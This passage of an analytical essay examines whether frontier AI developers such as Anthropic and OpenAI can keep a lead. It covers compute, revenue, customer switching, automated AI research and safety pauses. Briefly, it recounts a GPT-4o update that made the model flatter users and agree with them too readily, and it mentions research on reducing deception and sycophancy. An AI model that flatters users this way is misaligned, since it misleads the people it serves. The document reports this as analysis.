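|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | – | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 3.3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Of these five developers, the three with the most compute also had the three best models, but in a different order. Moonshot, which isn't in the table, was 5.2 points behind the leader in September, slightly ahead of Google, almost certainly with far less compute. Compute therefore seems to help developers get near the front, but not to determine which one leads.

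OpenAI had almost 50% more compute than Anthropic, but at this rate of growth a developer increases its compute by 50% in less than four months. A large lead in compute therefore lasts only if the leader keeps buying chips faster than everyone else.

Anthropic's spending on compute has recently grown faster than OpenAI's. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that each company will have data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If so, OpenAI's advantage in compute will have almost disappeared within a year.

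OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed contracts that run many years ahead. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, including the maximum amounts in capped contracts. Microsoft is third with $71 billion and Meta fourth with $65 billion. These totals understate what the largest technology companies can spend, because those companies build many of their own data centres. Epoch AI projected that the biggest cloud companies would make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone. Five of them own over 70% of the world's AI compute (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

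OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from richer companies, some of which also compete with them. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for that and part of a second site. A leader can't easily keep its rivals short of compute as long as suppliers are willing to sell to them too.

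A third developer would find it much harder to rent chips if the two leaders came to use most of the world's supply. Supply is already tight enough that the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the two leaders had 15–20% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it reaches 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. But they would then have little left to take from others, so their own compute could grow no faster than chip production.

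### Innovations that pay off more at larger scale

A richer developer may also get more out of the same idea. An innovation is scale-dependent if it saves a larger fraction of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A follower restricted to small runs would barely benefit from the method and might not even discover it.

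In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI describes evidence that a better design's advantage can grow with compute. Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16.

In that experiment, 30 times more compute made the gain about four times larger. If the pattern held at every scale, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would gain 2.6 times as much from adopting the transformer. Its tenfold advantage would become 26-fold, measured by the compute the old design would have needed to match each developer's results. For two developers as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were at the end of 2025, an advantage of 1.5 times would grow to only 1.7 times. Scale dependence therefore matters much more for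 a small company trying to join the leading group than for competition within it. It also widens the level gap more than the time lead, because a follower gets the same benefit as soon as it can afford an equally large training run.

The size of the effect in current models is very uncertain. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23, a hundred thousand times more. Two changes accounted for most of the gain they calculated, so scale dependence might be limited to a few rare innovations.

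### Training frontier models with under 10^26 operations

The main evidence that spending is not decisive comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that many of them used far fewer.

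That is little compute by the standards of 2025. The review *AI in 2025* puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 operations and xAI's Grok 4 at about 3 × 10^26, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a third as much compute as Grok 4.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small compared with the compute Anthropic has. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 could have completed the run in about two and a half days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the run would cost around $170 million, which many trailing developers could afford.

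Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the word "most" leaves open whether Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic led the ECI in 2026 only with those two models. McCandlish says that some models under the limit advanced the frontier, but he may have meant the frontier in a particular skill such as coding. If Fable exceeded the limit, Anthropic may have needed an unusually large run to take first place.

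Estimates in an Epoch AI essay weakly support Kaplan. The essay's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the central estimate implies that better software accounts for 62% of total progress on a logarithmic scale. The share is 33% at the low end of the interval and 74% at the high end.

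Software progress includes better data as well as better algorithms, and the essay suggests that data account for the larger part. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with other models and buy more from specialist companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. A rich follower can buy from the same suppliers, so data protect a leader less than a secret algorithm would.

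Better algorithms depend on compute, because finding them takes many experiments. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower that can afford the final run may be unable to afford the thousands of trials that show how to do it well. It can copy some of the results, but it will be late. Money therefore seems to buy a lead mainly by paying for more research, and a company can waste it on the wrong experiments.

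### Why Meta and xAI have not led

Neither Meta nor xAI has ever held first place on the ECI, although both have spent heavily. This is partly because their AI researchers had less compute than the companies' total spending suggests. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 about half of its chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Similarly, Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with other parts of the company.

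Meta and xAI also seem to have used compute less efficiently. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* describes a common belief that the makers of Grok and Llama used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. *AI in 2025* says that models with apparently smaller pretraining runs and better training afterwards beat Llama 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Very large models were expensive to run on the hardware available in 2025, so their developers could hardly afford to turn them into reasoning models, which produce far more text for each answer.

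OpenAI, the leader, made the same wrong choice with GPT-4.5. It could withstand the failure because it was already developing reasoning models, whereas Meta had nothing comparable when Llama 4 disappointed. This suggests that a large budget is most useful for pursuing several approaches at once, which makes one wrong choice less damaging.

xAI's decision to rent out Colossus 1 is harder to interpret. The site held about half of the company's compute at the end of 2025, and giving it to a competitor looks like an admission that Anthropic could earn more from the chips. But xAI was also planning to expand its second site to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so it may simply have been selling older capacity at a good price. In either case, compute went to the company with the most paying customers, which is one way that revenue can strengthen a lead.

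### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue

In August 2025 OpenAI had a large lead in revenue, with $13 billion a year to Anthropic's $5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). But since each company had passed $1 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* projected that Anthropic would move ahead by mid-2026 if those rates continued. OpenAI's revenue was 2.6 times Anthropic's, and at those rates Anthropic's would grow 2.9-fold a year relative to OpenAI's, so catching up would take less than 11 months.

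Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast because such fast growth usually slows, but the projection was roughly right. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's therefore fell from about 2.5 to about 0.6 in one year.

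Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out part of such sales. Axios reported in October 2026 that counting partners' sales in full had raised one estimate of OpenAI's annual revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. If the same 40% increase applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would be about 20% instead of 70%.

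Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Unusually fast growth tends to fade in other industries too, and 47% a quarter still multiplies revenue almost fivefold in a year. But the increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. If a larger customer base were making further growth easier, the increases should have grown. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which explains less than half of the difference. One quarter is too short to show a lasting change, and a chip shortage may have limited how much Anthropic could sell.

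### Whether revenue pays for a lead

Revenue protects a lead only if some is left over after the company has served its customers. Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but in the third it had an operating loss of $567 million on operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The company mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. It also spent $2 billion matching employees' donations to charity, and would have made a profit without that expense.

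These expenses include research on the next model, so breaking even means customers now pay for much of Anthropic's effort to stay ahead. In 2025, by contrast, the company expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, even under the "optimistic" projections in Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*.

Anthropic's revenue can't yet pay for its planned expansion, though. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments. At the end of September, Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover compute spending for more than three and a half years at the latest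 rate, or about 16 months if the bill kept quadrupling every year. Anthropic therefore needs much more revenue, more money from investors, or both.

OpenAI's accounts are the clearest evidence that a company with less revenue than the leader can match its spending. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, which implies that OpenAI spent around $21 billion. That was more than Anthropic spent, although OpenAI earned much less. In November, OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best model. Anthropic had done much the same in 2025, when it was the smaller company and investors covered its losses.

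Heavy spending on compute can protect a lead only while investors are willing to fund it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that heavy spending had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares, while Anthropic had persuaded investors that it was more disciplined. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly questioned in private whether the company could fund its future compute contracts if revenue didn't accelerate. A lead in revenue might therefore matter mostly because it makes raising money easier, and a company that lost investors' confidence could fall behind quickly.

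Large commitments can also hurt the company that makes them. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that are due whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. If customers moved to a rival's better model, Anthropic would lose the revenue but still owe most of the money. OpenAI has published much less about its terms, so it isn't clear which company is more exposed.

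### How easily customers switch

Businesses have tried to avoid depending on one developer. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported in spring 2026 that corporate technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch suppliers. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks said they wanted to offer employees a choice of models. Anthropic earns some of its revenue from subscriptions, but most comes from customers who pay for the amount of text its models process (*Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, MarketWatch, 2026), and these customers can move work elsewhere without cancelling a subscription.

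In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. New models gained users quickly, and demand for them settled within weeks. Some took customers from rivals, while others mostly attracted additional use. Many applications used several models at once. People who choose OpenRouter probably want to be able to switch models, so these results overstate how readily the average business switches.

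*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which includes data from Microsoft's cloud service, found frequent turnover among the leading models and no model that customers preferred for every purpose. Yet a 10% price cut raised a model's use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. Such a cut should have attracted far more business unless the models differ in ways that customers care about or switching takes some effort.

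Cheaper models also limit what a leader can charge. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier in performance. For at least some of their work, these customers have decided that a lead of several months isn't worth the extra price.

Anthropic could have risen without any customer leaving OpenAI, whose own revenue almost tripled, so its rise doesn't prove that customers switch easily. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue grew from about $5 billion last year to $27 billion this year, and Anthropic received about 70% of the increase. Even if every customer had been locked in at last year's level of spending, that would have protected less than a fifth of this year's revenue. Switching costs give a leader little security while most of the market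 is new business, but they should matter more once growth slows.

Agents could make it harder for customers to switch developers. A company that has built its work around Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex has to rewrite instructions, repeat security checks and retrain staff if it switches. Users who switch may also lose an assistant's memory of their past projects. But many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI adopted the next year, so customers can keep those connections when they change models. Axios reported that Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code by April 2026, which suggests that Anthropic's early coding customers had not prevented OpenAI from competing for the market.

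Cloud contracts may also lock customers in, but more to the cloud company than to the developer. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded its sales of OpenAI's models in April 2026. A business with a long Amazon contract can therefore switch between the two leading developers without approving a new vendor or receiving a separate bill.

Consumers may be less likely than businesses to switch providers. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and the experiments on web search found that many people stay with a familiar service because they have never seriously tried another. But Google took some of this consumer market from OpenAI in late 2025, and OpenAI missed its own targets for users and revenue.

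### What developers learn from their users

Having many users might help a developer improve its model, as clicks help improve a search engine. But additional clicks bring strongly diminishing returns in search, and feedback from conversations with a language model is harder to interpret. A click immediately shows which result someone preferred, whereas a person talking to a model often can't tell whether an answer is right, and may stop replying because the answer was perfect or because it was useless.

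User feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. More feedback of this kind would have made the problem worse.

Coding offers better feedback, because programmers accept or reject each suggestion and can run the result. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its autocomplete model on such decisions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a real but narrow improvement to the product.

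The leading developers also can't learn freely from their most valuable customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have generally promised businesses not to train on their data without permission. The two developers can still see how much customers use each feature and which problems they complain about, and can buy or create training data for the tasks involved. A follower with enough money can order similar data from the same suppliers.

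OpenAI had many times as many users as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic caught up on the ECI and overtook it in revenue. This suggests that the number of users is not decisive. However, Anthropic was popular with programmers, so it may have had more of the kind of use that a developer can learn from. A feedback loop is most likely to form in coding, because a computer can check the results of long coding tasks.

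## Whether automated AI research would let the leader pull away

A lead could also speed up a developer's own research, which would be a more direct advantage than having more users. AI developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. A better model does more of this work, which helps produce the next model sooner. The developer that trained it can use it months before selling it, while rivals work with weaker models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. Whitfill and Wu (2025) quote the remark in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

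If Amodei is right, AI meets the first condition for a lasting lead, because being ahead helps the leader progress faster. But every developer can use its AI to speed up its research, so the gap grows only if this feedback loop runs faster for the leader than for its rivals.

### How strongly research feeds back on itself

In this debate, software means everything that improves AI apart from more or faster chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Better software lets a developer run more automated researchers on the same chips, which then improve the software further. But developers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort.

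Researchers summarise the balance in one number, the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles the efficiency, which gives the developer twice as many AI researchers, and they complete the next doubling in the same time as the last. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows if r is below 1, because each takes longer.

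Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Epoch AI got central estimates above 1 when it used the number of published papers to measure research, but with very wide margins of error.

Epoch AI also tried estimating r from OpenAI's staff and compute. It assumed that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold, and that compute counted for two-thirds of the research input. Those figures give an r of about 0.96. If compute stopped growing and only the number of AI researchers increased, the relevant figure would be a third of that, about 0.32. One problem with the estimate is that its inputs leave out research done elsewhere, which also benefits OpenAI.

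The value of r determines whether better software makes the leader progress faster or slower than its rival. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is lower if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The table assumes that p is 0.3 and that neither developer copies the other.

| r | Time for the next doubling | Pace of a leader with software twice as efficient as its rival's |
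|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 27% slower |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 4% faster |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 16% faster |

If r is below 1, the rival gains on the leader because the leader reaches the harder problems first. Even at Forethought's median of 1.2, the leader improves only slightly faster than its rival. A twofold lead would become fourfold only after both developers had improved their software about a million-fold. If r were 3.6, a 24-fold improvement would be enough.

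Forethought guesses that after AI takes over the research, software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. A leader would slow down as it approached those limits, and followers could close the gap.

Automation itself would probably affect the gap more than r would. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. It expects software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. It estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Forethought acknowledges that these numbers rest partly on guesswork. The first developer to automate its research would be the only one progressing at this faster pace until a rival did the same.

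### Whether a shortage of compute would break the loop

Automated AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If every promising idea needs a large test run, most of a million additional researchers would be waiting for chips. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily thinking can replace experiments. The table shows the effect of multiplying labour by 900 while holding compute fixed, if the two start with equal weight.

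| σ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 300 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | None |

Forethought's model assumes that σ is 1. If compute also has two-thirds of the weight, as in Epoch AI's calculation, 900 times as much labour makes research about ten times as fast, which is close to Forethought's median.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In their baseline model, σ is 2.58, so a 10% rise in relative wages leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not stop the loop.

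Their alternative model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. With the same data, this model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The results differ because compute became much cheaper while models became much larger. As the price of compute fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting compute for staff. But the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies did not replace experiments with staff, which makes it look as if neither can replace the other.

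Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, but their alternative model depends on that number varying. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's experiments used more compute than its final training runs in 2024.

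If σ is low, automation would most help the company with the most chips for experiments, which would advance fastest even if a rival had a slightly better model. OpenAI and Anthropic may have about equal compute by the end of 2026, so neither would have much advantage over the other, but smaller developers could fall further behind.

The time needed to train each new generation of models also limits the loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, but a developer that uses these efficiency gains to shorten runs has less left to make the model more capable.

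### How much AI had sped up research by late 2026

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. VibeCodeHQ reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code as engineers had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's most capable model.

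Gains on individual tasks can be even larger. DrMBL's *Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Own Code* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on one test of making AI training code run faster, while skilled people typically achieve a fourfold speed-up.

None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The gain could be even smaller if researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

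METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure.

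*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

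Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently it thinks rivals could learn from how it speeds up its research.

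AI agents have also done well as alignment researchers, at least where success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

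Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested whether models could choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. If people still have to choose the projects, faster execution will speed up progress less than it speeds up individual tasks.

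The measured speed-up also doesn't seem limited to one company. Between the start of 2026 and mid-November, Anthropic went from five points behind OpenAI on the ECI to roughly level. If Anthropic had advanced at 28 points a year while OpenAI stayed at 14, it would have gained about 12 points on OpenAI, so OpenAI probably sped up too. This comparison is rough, because the scores come from different versions of the index and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been below 14. The best Chinese model also got closer to the frontier between January and September. Anthropic was behind on released models for much of this time, so its faster pace is weak evidence that being ahead makes a developer faster.

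### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when AI begins to speed up research. The value of that lead depends on the pace of progress and on how long the follower takes to copy each advance. The assumptions behind the table are that effective compute now grows tenfold a year and the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year.

| Pace of progress | Time the follower needs | Lead at today's pace | Gap in effective compute | Gap in ECI points |
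|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.5 |
| Ten times today's | 3 months | 30 months | 316-fold | 35 |
| Ten times today's | 1 month | 10 months | 6.8-fold | 12 |
| Ten times today's | 9 days | 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.5 |

If copying still takes three months when progress is ten times as fast, the leader gets ahead by what would be 30 months of progress at today's pace. A gap of 35 points is about as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the capability gap stays the same as today's and the follower closes it in about nine days.

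Some kinds of copying would speed up more than others. A follower's automated researchers could quickly turn a published idea into working code, and the follower could collect a released model's outputs within a day. Hiring people away from the leader would still take months. The leader could also slow copying by keeping its best model for its own research.

A follower that automated its own research three months after the leader and reached the same tenfold pace would stay three months behind, even if it copied nothing.

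So far, followers have sped up along with the leaders, and the best-funded rivals now match a new level of capability sooner than they matched GPT-4. This is some evidence against the 30-month case, but it comes from a period when people still directed the research. A developer whose AI did research without human direction might be harder to follow.

### When the leader slows down

A leader may also give up part of its lead on purpose. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for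 AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that advance the frontier, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The training delay may hardly slow research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

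The 14-day wait would set Anthropic back further if the company kept to it as AI took over its research, because the wait would apply to each new generation of models. Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

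A delay could affect Anthropic's place in the rankings more than these estimates suggest. If its next model comes out six weeks late and no better than planned, the company loses 1.6 points on the ECI at a pace of 14 points a year, or about three at twice that pace. Most changes of first place have involved margins that small. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the possible effect on the rankings, even if the delay sets Anthropic's research back only a few days.

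OpenAI has slowed down too, so Anthropic loses less ground by doing so. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training in August 2026, after a hack involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The leading developers are the first to build models with new risks, so being ahead may give them reasons to slow down. This counts against the premise that a lead doesn't slow the leader relative to its followers.

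Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and went on to build a far larger consumer business. Anthropic still caught up with OpenAI in capability and revenue by 2026.

Amodei wants American law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Lifland expects this to postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Two American rivals that both obeyed would keep roughly their present positions, but the wait could use up much of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He also supports export controls to keep Chinese developers behind.

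Another proposal would probably shrink leads within the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers pause at shared limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Kaplan explains that the limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The leader would reach each limit first, and followers could catch up while it waited.

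Amodei believes that leading helps Anthropic make the whole industry safer, because other companies copy the practices that attract staff and customers to the leader. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place, and that racing for the lead encourages others to race. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent without the lead, but less powerfully.

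Other critics doubt that Anthropic is giving up much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving staff from capabilities to safety is a real sacrifice. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

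Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. Even over six more generations, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. No American developer is that far ahead of China, so he concludes that such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement.
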